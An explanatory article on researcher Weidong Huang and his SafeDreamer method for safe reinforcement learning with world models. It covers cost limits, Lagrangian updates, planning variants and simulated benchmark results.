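# Weidong Huang on safe reinforcement learning with world models

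## Who Weidong Huang is, and how a cost limit expresses safety

Weidong Huang is a research engineer at the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI). He works on reinforcement learning, a way of training software agents by trial and error, and applies it to robots. His main contribution to AI safety is SafeDreamer, a method that trains an agent to do a task while staying under a limit on the harm it causes. The agent tries out actions in a world model, a learned simulator that predicts the results of each action.

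Huang earned a bachelor's degree from South China Normal University in 2021 and a master's from Beihang University in Beijing in 2024, according to the biographical note in Huang, Zhang and colleagues' *ECO* (2026), a paper on walking robots. He worked on SafeDreamer as a graduate student. According to a footnote in Huang, Ji and colleagues' *SafeDreamer* (2023), he did the work while visiting Peking University, where the paper's senior author, Yaodong Yang, is based. The Berggruen Institute's profile *Yaodong Yang* describes Yang's field as safe interaction between people and AI, and value alignment. On hdadong, his GitHub page from those years, Huang listed his research areas as safe reinforcement learning and model-based reinforcement learning.

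Several researchers share his name. The computer science bibliography dblp lists him as *Weidong Huang 0008*, next to seven others, one of them also at Beihang. His 2026 papers sit under a separate BIGAI entry in another index, CSAuthors' *Weidong Huang*, and it is the Beihang degree in the *ECO* biography that connects the two records. His main papers are these:

- May 2023: *OmniSafe*, a software library for safe reinforcement learning. Huang is seventh of ten authors.
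- July 2023: *SafeDreamer*, first titled *Safe DreamerV3*. Huang is lead author, and the paper appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2024.
- October 2023: *Safety-Gymnasium*, a set of simulated tasks for testing safe agents. Huang is fifth of ten authors.
- March 2025: Zhang, Cai and colleagues' *Differentiable Information Enhanced Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, on training robot controllers in simulators that also supply gradients. Huang is fourth of seven authors, already at BIGAI, and Yang is again the senior author.
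- January 2026: Huang, Li and colleagues' *Towards Bridging the Gap between Large-Scale Pretraining and Efficient Finetuning*, on adapting humanoid robots to new surroundings. Huang is lead author.
- February 2026: *ECO*, on limiting the energy a humanoid uses to walk. Huang is lead author, with Jingwen Zhang as an equal contributor.

Huang appears to have given no talks or interviews on AI safety, in English or Chinese. His GitHub page links to an account on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, but the evidence for his views comes from his papers, all of which he wrote with others.

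### Reward, cost and the limit

At each step, a robot carrying parcels across a warehouse is in some state (its position, its speed, what its camera shows) and takes an action, which leads to a new state. The designer's program then gives the robot a reward, such as one point for each parcel delivered. The policy is the rule that picks the action in each state, usually a neural network that gives every possible action a probability. Training adjusts the network to increase the total reward.

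Most papers discount that total: they multiply a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where γ is a number slightly below 1, so that an endless sum stays finite. With γ at 0.99, a parcel delivered 100 steps from now counts for about 0.37 of a parcel delivered now. The reward return of a policy π is the expected discounted total,

J_R(π) = E[ R_0 + γR_1 + γ²R_2 + … ],

where E averages over the possible starting states, the random choices of the policy and the randomness of the surroundings. Nothing in the sum refers to shelves or to people. If clipping a shelf saves two seconds per trip, training will favour clipping the shelf.

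Huang and his co-authors deal with this through the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), a formalism they take from a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. It adds a second number, the cost, which the designer attaches to unwanted events, for instance 1 for each collision. Cost has its own return, built in the same way:

J_C(π) = E[ C_0 + γC_1 + γ²C_2 + … ].

The designer also sets a limit b. The allowed policies are those with J_C(π) ≤ b, and the solution is the allowed policy with the highest J_R. Reward doesn't affect which policies are allowed, so if the limit is 2, a policy with a cost return of 3 is ruled out however many parcels it delivers.

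The definition allows several costs, each with its own limit, and a cost need not measure harm. In *ECO*, Huang and colleagues limit energy use and how far the robot's gait departs from symmetry. The definition does not specify what the costs should measure, and a collision that the cost function misses does not count toward any limit. Huang and colleagues cite AutoCost, a 2023 method by He and colleagues that searches automatically for a cost function, because a well-chosen one turned out to be crucial for reaching zero violations.

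### Why not just subtract a penalty?

The obvious alternative is to keep a single number and train on reward minus w times cost, with a weight w that the designer fixes in advance. Suppose the warehouse robot has three policies open to it. (The totals here are per episode, meaning one run of the task from start to finish, and leave out discounting.)

- Policy A rushes. It earns reward 20 at cost 50.
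- Policy B takes care. It earns reward 15 at cost 2.
- The idle policy never moves. It earns 0 at cost 0.

With a limit of 2, the robot picks B. With a penalty, its choice depends on the weight. At w = 0.05, A scores 17.5 and B scores 14.9, so the robot rushes and collides 50 times per episode. At w = 10, A scores −480 and B scores −5, so the robot picks the idle policy, which scores 0. Some weights in between lead to B, but the designer can't find them without knowing roughly how A and B perform, which nobody knows before training. The right weight, unlike the limit, also depends on the units of reward. At w = 0.2 the robot picks B, but if the reward per parcel is later raised from one point to ten, it picks A at the same weight.

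Huang and colleagues argue in *ECO* that the effect of a reward weight is hard to predict, and that testing a single value can take hours or days of training. A badly balanced weight can give a robot that saves energy but walks unsteadily, or one that walks steadily but wastes power. They had a similar problem with P3O, an existing constrained method that applies a penalty with a fixed coefficient until the limit is met. Small coefficients slowed training, and large ones made the robot overcautious.

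A limit can still need some tuning. Energy has no limit as natural as "no collisions", and the *ECO* team found its energy limits by a step-by-step search. But the search was over a physical quantity, which an engineer can reason about.

### The Lagrange multiplier

A CMDP states what to find and leaves open how to find it. Neural networks train by following the slope of a single score, and "highest reward among the allowed policies" has no such slope. The standard remedy, and the one in both *SafeDreamer* and *ECO*, is the Lagrangian:

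L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ (J_C(π) − b), with λ ≥ 0.

Here λ is the Lagrange multiplier, which sets how heavily L penalizes cost. Training looks for the policy with the largest L when λ is chosen to make L as small as possible for that policy. This is equivalent to the original problem. If a policy breaks the limit, J_C − b is positive, so increasing λ lowers L without bound. If a policy keeps to the limit, J_C − b is zero or negative, so L is smallest at λ = 0, where it equals J_R. The best policy is therefore the one with the highest J_R among those that keep to the limit.

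No computer runs λ to infinity. In practice training alternates: improve the policy a little at the current price, then adjust the price. The slope of L with respect to λ is −(J_C − b), so a downhill step is

λ ← max(0, λ + η (J_C − b)),

where η is a small step size. The price rises while the policy is over the limit and falls while it is under.

With b = 2, policy A scores 20 − λ(50 − 2) = 20 − 48λ. Policy B scores 15 − λ(2 − 2) = 15, whatever λ is. B scores higher than A when 15 > 20 − 48λ, which means λ exceeds 5/48, or about 0.104. Suppose λ starts at 0, η = 0.001, and training finds the better of the two policies each time. While A scores higher, each update adds 0.001 × 48 = 0.048 to λ.

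| Updates so far | λ | Score of A | Score of B | Policy chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20.0 | 15 | A |
| 1 | 0.048 | 17.7 | 15 | A |
| 2 | 0.096 | 15.4 | 15 | A |
| 3 | 0.144 | 13.1 | 15 | B |

After the third update, B is the selected policy, its cost equals the limit, and λ stops changing. For any fixed λ, the Lagrangian ranks policies exactly as a penalty with weight λ would, because the extra term λb is the same for every policy. The advantage over a fixed penalty is that λ adjusts automatically until the limit holds. Here it also stops well below 7.5, the value above which the idle policy would score higher than B.

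In real training, the algorithm changes the network's behaviour gradually rather than choosing among three policies, and it has to estimate J_C from limited experience.

### What the average leaves open

J_C is an expectation, so the limit applies to the average over episodes. If 99 of 100 episodes pass without incident and one has a cost of 200, the average is 2 and the policy is within the limit. A policy that has exactly two light collisions in every episode is also within the limit. The difference would matter a great deal to a warehouse manager, but the CMDP ranks the two policies by reward alone.

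Limiting the average does give some protection. If cost is never negative, then by Markov's inequality the chance of an episode with cost k or more is at most b/k. With b = 2, a cost of 200 can occur in at most one episode in a hundred, so the example above is the worst case. With a limit of 0.1, the bound falls to one in two thousand. At b = 0, each episode has zero cost with probability one. This is a good reason to aim for limits close to zero.

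Some researchers aim for the stronger property directly. Sootla and colleagues' Sauté method (2022) builds the constraint into the agent's state and reshapes the objective. It aims to meet the constraint "almost surely", meaning with probability one. Huang and colleagues consider this progress but are unconvinced by the results so far. They say that policies from Sauté and several other safe methods are too fragile to cope with random environments, and still violate the constraint when the cost limit is zero.

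The agent can still cause harm during training, because the limit describes the policy that training should end with, and the multiplier rises only after the agent has exceeded the limit. In the table above, the robot runs policy A three times, with 50 collisions per episode, before switching to B. Those collisions do no damage in a simulator, but on hardware, harm during training can be the main danger. Huang and colleagues say in their January 2026 paper that adapting a policy directly in a new environment often leads to unsafe actions, because the agent explores by acting partly at random. Humanoids are especially vulnerable, since a small push can topple a robot standing on one foot.

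Agents that learn from a world model have one more gap. In Huang and colleagues' formulation of the problem SafeDreamer solves, the return held under b is the one the world model predicts. If the model is wrong about where collisions happen, a policy can satisfy the constraint in the model's predictions and still break it on the warehouse floor.

### The trouble near zero

A limit close to zero is the most useful kind, but it is also where the older methods did worst. Citing He and colleagues' AutoCost paper, Huang and colleagues report that as the limit approaches zero, Lagrangian methods often either break it or keep to it but fail to complete the task. Huang and colleagues attribute these failures largely to errors in the critic, the network that estimates future cost.

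In the warehouse example, errors in the critic's cost estimates can produce both failures. Set b = 0 and add a policy C, which earns reward 14 and has a true cost of zero. C is the right choice. But J_C − b can no longer be negative, so λ can never fall, and it keeps rising as long as random exploration causes occasional collisions. Now suppose the critic wrongly expects C to cost 0.5 per episode. C's score becomes 14 − 0.5λ, and once λ passes 28 the idle policy looks better, so the robot stops moving. If the critic instead wrongly expects B to cost nothing, B scores 15 whatever the value of λ, so it always beats C and the robot keeps colliding twice an episode. With a limit of 25, errors of this size would hardly matter.

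An agent with an accurate simulator could avoid much of this by trying out sequences of actions in advance and choosing one with high reward and almost no cost. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work that did this, and name two obstacles. Nobody has an exact simulator for tasks like driving by camera alone. Planning far ahead also takes a lot of computation, so planners look only a short way ahead and can choose a path that is safe for the next few steps but unsafe later. SafeDreamer was their attempt to overcome both obstacles with a world model that the agent learns from its own experience and that predicts both reward and cost.

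## How SafeDreamer trains an agent to avoid harm

Huang and colleagues built SafeDreamer on DreamerV3, a 2023 algorithm by Danijar Hafner and colleagues. DreamerV3 learns a world model and trains a policy inside it, but it deals only with reward. SafeDreamer also trains the world model to predict cost and adds a second critic that estimates future cost. Its three variants use these predictions in different ways to choose actions.

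All three variants share the same training loop. The agent starts by acting at random, to collect some experience. After that, the program repeats these steps:

1. Take 64 stretches of stored experience, each 16 steps long, and improve the world model on them.
2. Run the world model forward from those situations to produce imagined experience, and use it to improve the critics and the policy.
3. Let the agent act in the real environment for an episode, and store what happened.

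### The world model

A camera image of 64 by 64 pixels holds thousands of numbers, most of them irrelevant to whether the robot is about to hit something. The world model therefore works with a compact state, s_t, which has two parts. The first, z_t, summarizes the current image in 48 variables, each with 48 possible values. The second, h_t, is a memory of earlier steps, which the robot needs to avoid obstacles that are no longer in view, such as a shelf the camera has turned away from.

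The model has these components, all of them neural networks:

- The encoder takes the image and the memory h_t, and produces z_t.
- The sequence model takes the previous state and the action, and produces the new memory h_t and a guess ẑ_t at what the encoder will produce.
- Three decoders take the state and predict the image, the reward and the cost.

When the agent predicts future steps, it has no image to encode, so it uses the guess ẑ_t in place of z_t. The program can then feed any list of actions into the model and read off the predicted reward and cost at each step. In one demonstration, Huang and colleagues gave the model 25 frames of video and had it predict the next 45 steps from the actions alone.

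Training lowers the following loss, added up over the steps of each stretch:

0.1 · KL[z_t ‖ sg(ẑ_t)] + 0.5 · KL[sg(z_t) ‖ ẑ_t] − ln p(image) − ln p(reward) − ln p(cost)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and it is zero when they match. The stop-gradient operator, sg, holds whatever is inside it fixed, so that training changes only the other side of the comparison. The terms do different jobs:

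- **−ln p(image), −ln p(reward) and −ln p(cost)** score the decoders. Here p is the probability that a decoder gave to what actually happened. If the robot hit a shelf and the cost decoder had given that a probability of 0.5, the cost term is 0.69. If the decoder had given it 0.01, the term is 4.6. The cost term also trains the encoder, since the decoder can predict a collision only if z_t or h_t holds the relevant information.
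- **0.5 · KL[sg(z_t) ‖ ẑ_t]** trains the sequence model to guess what the encoder will produce. Without this, imagined futures would drift away from real ones.
- **0.1 · KL[z_t ‖ sg(ẑ_t)]** trains the encoder to produce summaries that the sequence model can guess. The weight is small, and a large one could lead the encoder to drop useful details only because they are hard to predict.

### The critics

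An imagined run lasts 15 steps. The agent repeats each action four times, so 15 steps in the model cover 60 of the 1,000 steps in an episode. The critics estimate what comes after the imagined run.

The cost critic V learns from a target G_C, which combines the world model's predicted costs with the critic's own estimates:

G_C(s_t) = c_t + γ [ (1 − m) V(s_{t+1}) + m G_C(s_{t+1}) ]

At the end of the imagined run, G_C is V. The mixture is set by m. (In the literature, m is written as λ and the method is called TD(λ), but here λ is the Lagrange multiplier.) With m = 1, the target adds up the predicted costs of the whole run and uses the critic only for what follows, while with m = 0 it uses the critic after a single step. SafeDreamer uses 0.95, so most of the weight is on the world model's predictions. The discount γ is 0.997, so a collision 250 decisions ahead, a full episode away, counts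 0.47 times as much as one now. The reward critic has a target of the same form, G_R.

Costs are hard to learn because they are zero for long stretches and then arrive in bursts. SafeDreamer uses methods from DreamerV3 to keep an occasional large cost from dominating training. It first compresses each target x with the function sign(x) · ln(|x| + 1), which turns 100 into about 4.6. The critic then outputs probabilities over fixed values between −20 and 20, rather than a single number. A target between two fixed values is split between them. If the values were one unit apart, a target of 4.6 would put a probability of 0.4 on 4 and 0.6 on 5.

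### OSRP: planning before every action

The simplest variant is OSRP, short for online safety-reward planning. It searches for a good sequence of actions before every real action, using the constrained cross-entropy method, which Huang and colleagues take from a 2018 paper by Min Wen and Ufuk Topcu. The planner keeps a normal distribution for each of the next 15 actions, with a mean and a spread, and improves these distributions in rounds:

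1. Draw 500 action sequences from the current distributions.
2. Run each sequence through the world model to predict its reward and cost.
3. Discard the sequences whose predicted cost is too high.
4. Rank the rest by predicted reward, including the reward critic's estimate of what follows the 15th step, and keep the best few.
5. Set the means and spreads to those of the sequences kept.

After six rounds, the planner draws one sequence from the final distributions. The agent executes only the first action, looks at the new image, and plans again. Each decision takes 500 × 6 × 15 = 45,000 imagined steps.

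When the input is a short list of sensor readings instead of images, the planner adds 25 action sequences in each round from a policy trained only on reward. These sequences steer the search toward actions that complete the task.

Sometimes too few sequences are safe. Suppose the warehouse robot is rolling fast toward a shelf, and only three of the 500 sequences avoid it. If the planner needs more than three, it ignores reward for that round and ranks all 500 by predicted cost, lowest first. The next round samples new sequences close to the least harmful ones, so more of them should miss the shelf. Once enough do, the planner goes back to ranking by reward. If no round finds enough, the robot takes the least harmful option it has found.

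### The safety filter

To decide whether a sequence is safe, the planner scales its predicted cost up to a whole episode and compares the result with the limit b:

(predicted cost / H) × L < b

H is the number of steps planned and L is the length of an episode. With H = 15, L = 1,000 and an episode cost limit of b = 2, the predicted cost of a sequence must stay below 2 × 15 / 1,000 = 0.03. A sequence that is certain to cause one collision has a cost of 1 and fails. A sequence with a 2% chance of one collision has an expected cost of 0.02 and passes, while one with a 4% chance has an expected cost of 0.04 and fails.

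Huang and colleagues define L only as the episode length, which could mean 1,000 steps or 250 decisions. If L counts decisions, the allowance is 0.12, and a sequence with an 11% chance of a collision would pass. A similar planner in OmniSafe, a library that Huang helped to write, uses 1,000, but SafeDreamer has its own code. A sequence that is certain to cause a collision fails under either reading.

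The filter uses only the cost decoder's predictions for the 15 steps and leaves out the cost critic, to keep the critic's errors out of the safety check.

### Why the limit is 2 and not 0

A cost limit of zero (b = 0) is the natural choice for an agent that should never collide, but it can keep the agent from learning its task. Huang and colleagues found that the cost decoder, which is never perfect, can predict a very small positive cost even in a completely safe state. Every sequence then fails the filter, so at every step the planner ranks sequences by lowest cost instead of reward.

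A limit of 2 leaves room for these errors by allowing an average predicted cost of 0.002 per step when L is 1,000. In an October 2023 version of the paper, Huang and colleagues report that the planning variants struggled to converge at limits of 1 or below. With a limit of 2 in the vision tasks, all three variants converged to nearly zero cost. The limit therefore serves mainly as a tolerance for prediction error, not as permission for two collisions per episode. The right value then depends on how accurate the world model is, which removes some of the advantage that a cost limit has over a penalty weight.

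For tasks with sensor readings, Huang and colleagues did set the limit to zero. There the program works out the cost from the predicted readings and doesn't use the cost decoder directly. If a predicted reading puts the robot clearly away from every obstacle, the cost can come out as exactly zero. (The filter must then accept a cost equal to the limit, as OmniSafe's planner does. The printed formula requires a cost strictly below it, which is impossible at zero.)

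### OSRP-Lag: hazards beyond the horizon

The filter can't detect a hazard more than 15 steps ahead. A robot may turn into a narrow aisle because the next 15 steps are clear, and then be unable to get out without scraping a shelf.

OSRP-Lag addresses this by using the cost critic again. It keeps the filter, but ranks the remaining sequences by G_R − λ G_C instead of G_R alone. Suppose a narrow aisle has a predicted reward of 10 and a predicted long-run cost of 3, while a wide aisle has a reward of 9.8 and a cost of 0.5. Both pass the filter, and OSRP picks the narrow aisle. With λ = 0.1, OSRP-Lag scores the narrow aisle at 9.7 and the wide one at 9.75, so it picks the wide one.

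The cost critic probably overestimates future harm. In this variant, the critics learn from imagined runs of the policy trained on reward alone, so the cost critic estimates the harm that would follow if that policy took over after the 15th step. In fact, the planner will still be choosing the actions.

OSRP-Lag sets λ with a method from *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020), which addresses a weakness of the ordinary update. Under that update, λ has risen too high by the time cost comes down to the limit. λ then falls slowly, cost rises again, and the two can oscillate throughout training. In the paper's experiments, raising the step size removed the oscillations, but λ then fluctuated so much that the agent earned less reward.

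Their solution is a PID controller (proportional, integral, derivative), a standard device in engineering for holding a quantity at a target. After each episode with cost J_C, it computes:

- P = J_C − b, the current excess
- I ← max(0, I + J_C − b), the accumulated excess
- D = max(0, J_C − previous J_C), the latest rise
- λ = max(0, K_P · P + K_I · I + K_D · D)

When K_P and K_D are zero, this is the ordinary update. The P term makes the Lagrange multiplier respond immediately to a violation, and the D term raises it while cost is still climbing toward the limit. In tests on simulated robots, Stooke and colleagues found that the P term damped the oscillations while reward stayed high, and that the D term kept cost from overshooting the limit.

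SafeDreamer sets K_P to 0.1 and both K_I and K_D to 0.01, and caps the multiplier λ at 0.1. An episode that exceeds the limit by 1 is enough to push λ to the cap, so one unit of predicted long-run cost outweighs at most 0.1 units of reward. Most of the protection therefore has to come from the filter, and λ mainly affects the choice between sequences with similar rewards.

The SafeDreamer paper prints a different update for I, I ← max(0, I + D). Since D is never negative, I would never fall. Every rise in cost during training would add to it, and once the rises totaled 30, λ would stay at its cap forever, even if the agent never collided again, because at zero cost K_P · P is −0.2 and K_I · I would be 0.3. This is probably a misprint, since the text says the update follows Stooke and colleagues.

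### BSRP-Lag: training a safe policy in the background

Planning can be too slow for robots that have to react quickly, so Huang and colleagues also offer BSRP-Lag, where BSRP stands for background safety-reward planning. It uses the world model only during training, to teach a policy to avoid harm. The trained policy then picks each action directly, without searching through imagined futures. They give no timings, but this must be much faster, since the planner needs 45,000 imagined steps to choose each action.

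The policy trains on imagined runs of 15 steps that start from real situations in the stored experience. Its loss is:

−Σ_t [ G_R(s_t) + η · entropy(π) − Ψ(G_C(s_t)) ]

Lowering the loss raises the expected reward and lowers the penalty Ψ on cost. The entropy term rewards some randomness in the policy, so that the agent keeps exploring. In the paper, the minus sign appears to cover only the reward term, so lowering the loss would make the policy less random and more harmful, the reverse of the stated aim. The formula above therefore applies the minus sign to the whole sum. The formula for the policy trained on reward alone has the same problem with its entropy term. The paper also places the returns inside a stop-gradient. Huang and colleagues explain in the October 2023 version that this freezes the world model and the critics but still lets the policy learn from the returns, which a stop-gradient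 would seem to prevent.

The penalty comes from the augmented Lagrangian method, which adds a squared term to the ordinary Lagrangian. Write Δ = G_C(s_t) − b for the excess, and μ for a positive number that starts at about 1 and grows slowly. Then:

- If λ + μΔ ≥ 0, the penalty is Ψ = λΔ + (μ/2)Δ², and λ becomes λ + μΔ.
- Otherwise Ψ = −λ²/(2μ), and λ becomes 0.

When λ = 0.5 and μ = 1, exceeding the cost limit by 3 gives a penalty of 1.5 + 4.5 = 6 and raises λ to 3.5. If cost is instead 1 below the limit, λ + μΔ is −0.5, so the second case applies. The penalty is constant, so small changes in cost don't affect training, and λ drops to zero.

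The squared term makes the penalty react faster. The slope of Ψ with respect to cost is λ + μΔ, which is the value λ will take at its next update, so the policy trains with that value before the update happens. Stooke and colleagues point out that a squared penalty damps the swings in much the same way as the P term of their controller.

To bring BSRP-Lag closer to zero cost, Huang and colleagues also changed how they calculate an episode's cost when updating the policy and the multiplier. They use the sum of the cost returns over the imagined steps, which is 15 times their average, so the same limit becomes much stricter.

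BSRP-Lag has no filter, so a limit of zero doesn't halt it. The limit affects the agent only through the penalty, and reward still counts when the agent can't meet the limit. Huang and colleagues report that BSRP-Lag works with a limit of zero on some tasks, though it needs more experience to do so.

BSRP-Lag depends more heavily than OSRP-Lag on the accuracy of the world model. OSRP-Lag sets its multiplier from the cost of real episodes, so a collision that the model failed to predict still raises the multiplier. BSRP-Lag uses imagined cost instead, so if the model misses some kind of hazard, the multiplier stays low until training on real collisions has corrected the model.

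### Which variant suits which task

BSRP-Lag is faster than the planning variants and better suited to tasks that need precise movements among stationary objects. In one test, a robot had to push a box to a target, and the best way was to wedge its head into a gap in the box. BSRP-Lag learned to do this, but both planning variants had difficulty finding the technique. Huang and colleagues suggest that 15 steps and a few hundred sequences were too few to find such a precise movement.

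OSRP earned more reward than BSRP-Lag in a task where the robot pressed buttons while avoiding moving objects, perhaps because it predicted the objects' movements anew before every action.

OSRP-Lag is the cautious choice for crowded spaces, where a path that is clear for 15 steps can easily lead to a collision later. It also suits cases where collisions during training matter. In the October 2023 version of the paper, its average cost over all of training was about 30% lower than either other variant's.

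## How safe agents are tested, and how SafeDreamer scored

Huang and colleagues tested SafeDreamer only in simulation, mostly in Safety-Gymnasium, a set of robot tasks with separate scores for reward and cost. Huang also co-wrote the paper that introduced Safety-Gymnasium, which appeared at the machine learning conference NeurIPS.

### Robots, tasks and hazards

The name of a task gives the robot, the job and the difficulty. In PointGoal1, a robot called Point has to reach a series of goals at level 1. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Gymnasium*, describe five main robots. Point has one control for driving and one for turning. Car has two separately driven wheels, and Racecar steers with its front wheels like a real car. Ant and Doggo walk on four legs. The robots do these jobs:

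- Goal: drive to a target, which then moves somewhere else.
- Button: press whichever button is lit.
- Push: move a box to a target.
- Circle: move along a circle without leaving a permitted zone.
- Run: cross to the other side of the map.
- Velocity: move as fast as possible without breaking a speed limit. These tasks also use other simulated bodies, including a humanoid.

A robot incurs cost when it enters a marked danger area, touches a pillar, knocks a fragile vase or runs into a "gremlin", an object that moves by itself. In the Velocity tasks, every step above the speed limit costs 1. Higher levels have more to avoid. On the simulated building site, for example, level 0 has nothing to avoid, level 1 adds hazards and level 2 adds more.

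The vision tasks replace sensor readings with camera images, with or without depth, and include a building site and a racetrack. In the multi-agent tasks, several agents each control part of the same body, such as one leg of Ant. They share a reward, but each has its own cost limits. In another group of tasks, two robotic hands throw and catch a ball, and the cost is 1 whenever a joint in the forefinger turns more than 10° to either side, half its normal range.

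Safety-Gymnasium builds on Safety Gym, which OpenAI released in 2019 with three robots and three tasks. Safety Gym relied on software that had no updates after 2021. Ji and colleagues replaced that software, which also doubled the speed of rendering images on an ordinary processor, and fixed a simulated distance sensor that missed low objects. Safety Gym recorded costs only as 0 or 1 by default, so nudging a vase counted the same as sending it flying. Safety-Gymnasium can assign a higher cost to the harder hit.

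The authors acknowledge that the tasks leave out many kinds of safety requirement, including those that arise when people and AI systems work together. They also warn that results may not carry over to complex real-world uses.

### SafePO and OmniSafe

The same paper introduced SafePO, a library of 16 safe learning algorithms, each in a single file so that researchers can read it on its own. Researchers often compare SafeDreamer with two of them, PPO-Lag and CPO. PPO-Lag adds a Lagrange multiplier to PPO, a standard algorithm that ignores cost. CPO (constrained policy optimization) makes only small changes to the policy, which should keep it near or within the cost limit. It predicts the effect of each change with an approximation that is sometimes wrong.

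Ji and colleagues tested the library with a cost limit of 25 per episode. These are the scores with sensor readings as input:

| Task | Method | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | PPO | 26.3 | 48.2 |
| PointGoal1 | CPO | 20.5 | 27.4 |
| PointGoal1 | PPO-Lag | 12.5 | 37.6 |
| PointButton1 | PPO | 26.1 | 151.4 |
| PointButton1 | CPO | 3.2 | 40.2 |
| PointButton1 | PPO-Lag | 5.8 | 33.0 |

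Both safe methods exceeded even this loose limit, and on PointButton1 they also lost most of the reward. They did much better in the Velocity tasks, where PPO-Lag cut cost by 98% but lost 45% of the reward. Layouts in the navigation tasks are far more random, which makes a policy's cost harder to control.

OmniSafe covers more kinds of algorithm. Ji, Zhou and colleagues (2023) list more than 30 algorithms in *OmniSafe*, including methods that plan with a learned model and methods that learn only from stored data. OpenAI's earlier library had four and had not been maintained. OmniSafe's parts are interchangeable, so a researcher can switch from an ordinary CMDP to the Sauté version by replacing one component. It can also spread training over several processes. Huang is not one of the three core developers named in the paper, but the SafeDreamer team took CPO, PPO-Lag and several other baselines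 from OmniSafe.

### What the tests measure

Huang and colleagues use three measures, all from the Safety Gym paper:

- The reward return is the total reward in an episode, averaged over ten test episodes of 1,000 steps.
- The cost return is the total cost in an episode, averaged in the same way.
- The cost rate is all the cost incurred during training, divided by the number of training steps.

The two returns are undiscounted, and the agent doesn't learn during test episodes. The cost rate includes harm done during training, which the final tests don't measure. An agent that has 20,000 collisions in 2 million training steps has a cost rate of 0.01, or an average of ten collisions per episode, even if it never collides again.

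Agents that keep their cost within the limit are ranked by reward, as in any CMDP, and if rewards are similar, the one whose cost fell faster ranks higher. Low cost alone is weak evidence that an agent is good, because each episode starts with the robot clear of obstacles, so a robot that never moves has a cost of zero.

### The main experiment

The main test used five tasks with only camera images as input: PointGoal1, PointGoal2, PointButton1, PointPush1 and CarGoal1. Huang and colleagues ran each experiment five times and compared the methods after 2 million steps. BSRP-Lag, the SafeDreamer variant that acts without planning, earned about as much reward as LAMBDA, an earlier method, with 94.3% less cost. On PointGoal1 and PointPush1, SafeDreamer matched the reward of DreamerV3, which ignores cost. The team describes SafeDreamer as the first algorithm to reach nearly zero cost in this benchmark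 from images alone.

The competing methods control cost in different ways:

| Method | Model of the surroundings | How it controls cost |
|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lag | None | Lagrange multiplier |
| CPO | None | Restricts each change to the policy |
| Safe SLAC | Learned, used to summarize images | Lagrange multiplier |
| LAMBDA | Learned, with estimates of its uncertainty | Lagrange multiplier, with pessimistic cost estimates from imagined runs |
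| MPC:sim | The true simulator | Searches for safe action sequences before every action |
| SafeDreamer | Learned | Lagrange multiplier, planning, or both |

Safe SLAC reduced cost only to a certain level, a limit Huang and colleagues attribute to errors in its model. LAMBDA is the method most similar to BSRP-Lag, since both train a policy on imagined runs with the same kind of penalty. But LAMBDA extends the first version of Dreamer, which lacks DreamerV3's techniques for stabilizing training. Some of the 94.3% may therefore come from the newer Dreamer rather than from how SafeDreamer handles cost.

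A perfect model isn't enough to keep an agent safe. MPC:sim, which plans with the real simulator, struggled to stay safe on PointButton1, where the obstacles move. Huang and colleagues attribute this to its short planning horizon and its lack of a cost critic. That can't be the whole explanation if OSRP did well there, because OSRP doesn't use the cost critic either. MPC:sim also searched only 150 action sequences per round, against 500 for SafeDreamer, because running the real simulator takes a lot of computation.

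### Driving tests

Huang and colleagues also compared BSRP-Lag with DreamerV3 on two racing tasks. In Car-Racing, the agent sees the car from above and incurs a cost of 1 for every step in which a wheel skids. In FormulaOne, a vision task from Safety-Gymnasium, the agent has to avoid barriers and fences.

| Task | Method | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Racing | SafeDreamer | 763.1 | 0.04 |
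| Car-Racing | DreamerV3 | 775.1 | 580.1 |
| FormulaOne | SafeDreamer | 25.3 | 0.43 |
| FormulaOne | DreamerV3 | 32.2 | 56.4 |

SafeDreamer earned less than 2% less reward than DreamerV3 when avoiding skids, and 21% less when avoiding barriers. Car-Racing generates a new track for every episode, so the agent can't have succeeded by memorizing one. Since DreamerV3 isn't trained to reduce cost, these results show how much reward SafeDreamer gives up for safety, but not whether it beats other safe methods at racing.

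The third driving test was MetaDrive, a traffic simulator in which colliding or leaving the road adds 1 to the agent's cost. After 4 million steps of training, SafeDreamer reached its destination in all ten test drives, with an average cost of 2.2. A version of PPO with an adjusted reward arrived 72% of the time, with a cost of 14.1. SafeDreamer had learned to stop when traffic ahead was dense and to drive on once it thinned out.

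This is weaker evidence than the racing results. Training and testing used the same road, with only the vehicles' positions changing, so the test can't show how the agent would drive elsewhere. A cost of 2.2 per trip is also far from zero for a car. And ten successes out of ten are consistent with a true failure rate as high as 26%, at the 95% confidence level.

### Safety depends on the world model

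Huang and colleagues removed or changed parts of the world model to see which matter for safety. The clearest result came from PointGoal1, where they stopped training the model to reconstruct the camera image. Reward then rose more slowly, and cost didn't fall. Reconstruction probably helps because it forces the model's compact state to keep details that the cost decoder needs, such as the position of obstacles.

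On PointGoal2, a larger z_t (the summary of the current image) led to a bigger drop in cost. This fits the same explanation, because a crowded scene has more details for the summary to hold. But neither experiment proves the explanation, because the team inferred the accuracy of the cost predictions from the agent's behavior.

Giving unsafe steps more weight when training the cost decoder also helped. Such steps are rare, so a decoder can get a good score while mostly ignoring them. Suppose 1 step in 100 is unsafe and the decoder can't tell which. Its best prediction is a 1% chance of harm at every step. If unsafe steps count ten times as much, the best prediction becomes 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.99), or about 9%. So the weight can make the model learn more from collisions, but it can also make it overestimate danger when it is unsure. BSRP-Lag, the variant in this experiment, can tolerate some overestimation,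 but the planning variants might not, because their safety filter could reject every action sequence. Huang and colleagues recommend tuning the weight for each environment.

They also varied the cost limit. Lower limits brought cost closer to zero but tended to reduce reward, even with a good world model.

### Was the comparison fair?

Safe SLAC, LAMBDA and the model-free methods usually run with a cost limit of 25. Comparing them near zero cost required a lower limit, so Huang and colleagues used 2. Most of the other settings came from work at the looser limit, and might not be the best ones for the stricter test. However, the team made some changes that should help the baselines. It gave the model-free methods larger networks, with four hidden layers of 512 units instead of two layers of 64, and adjusted the discount on cost for the Sauté methods.

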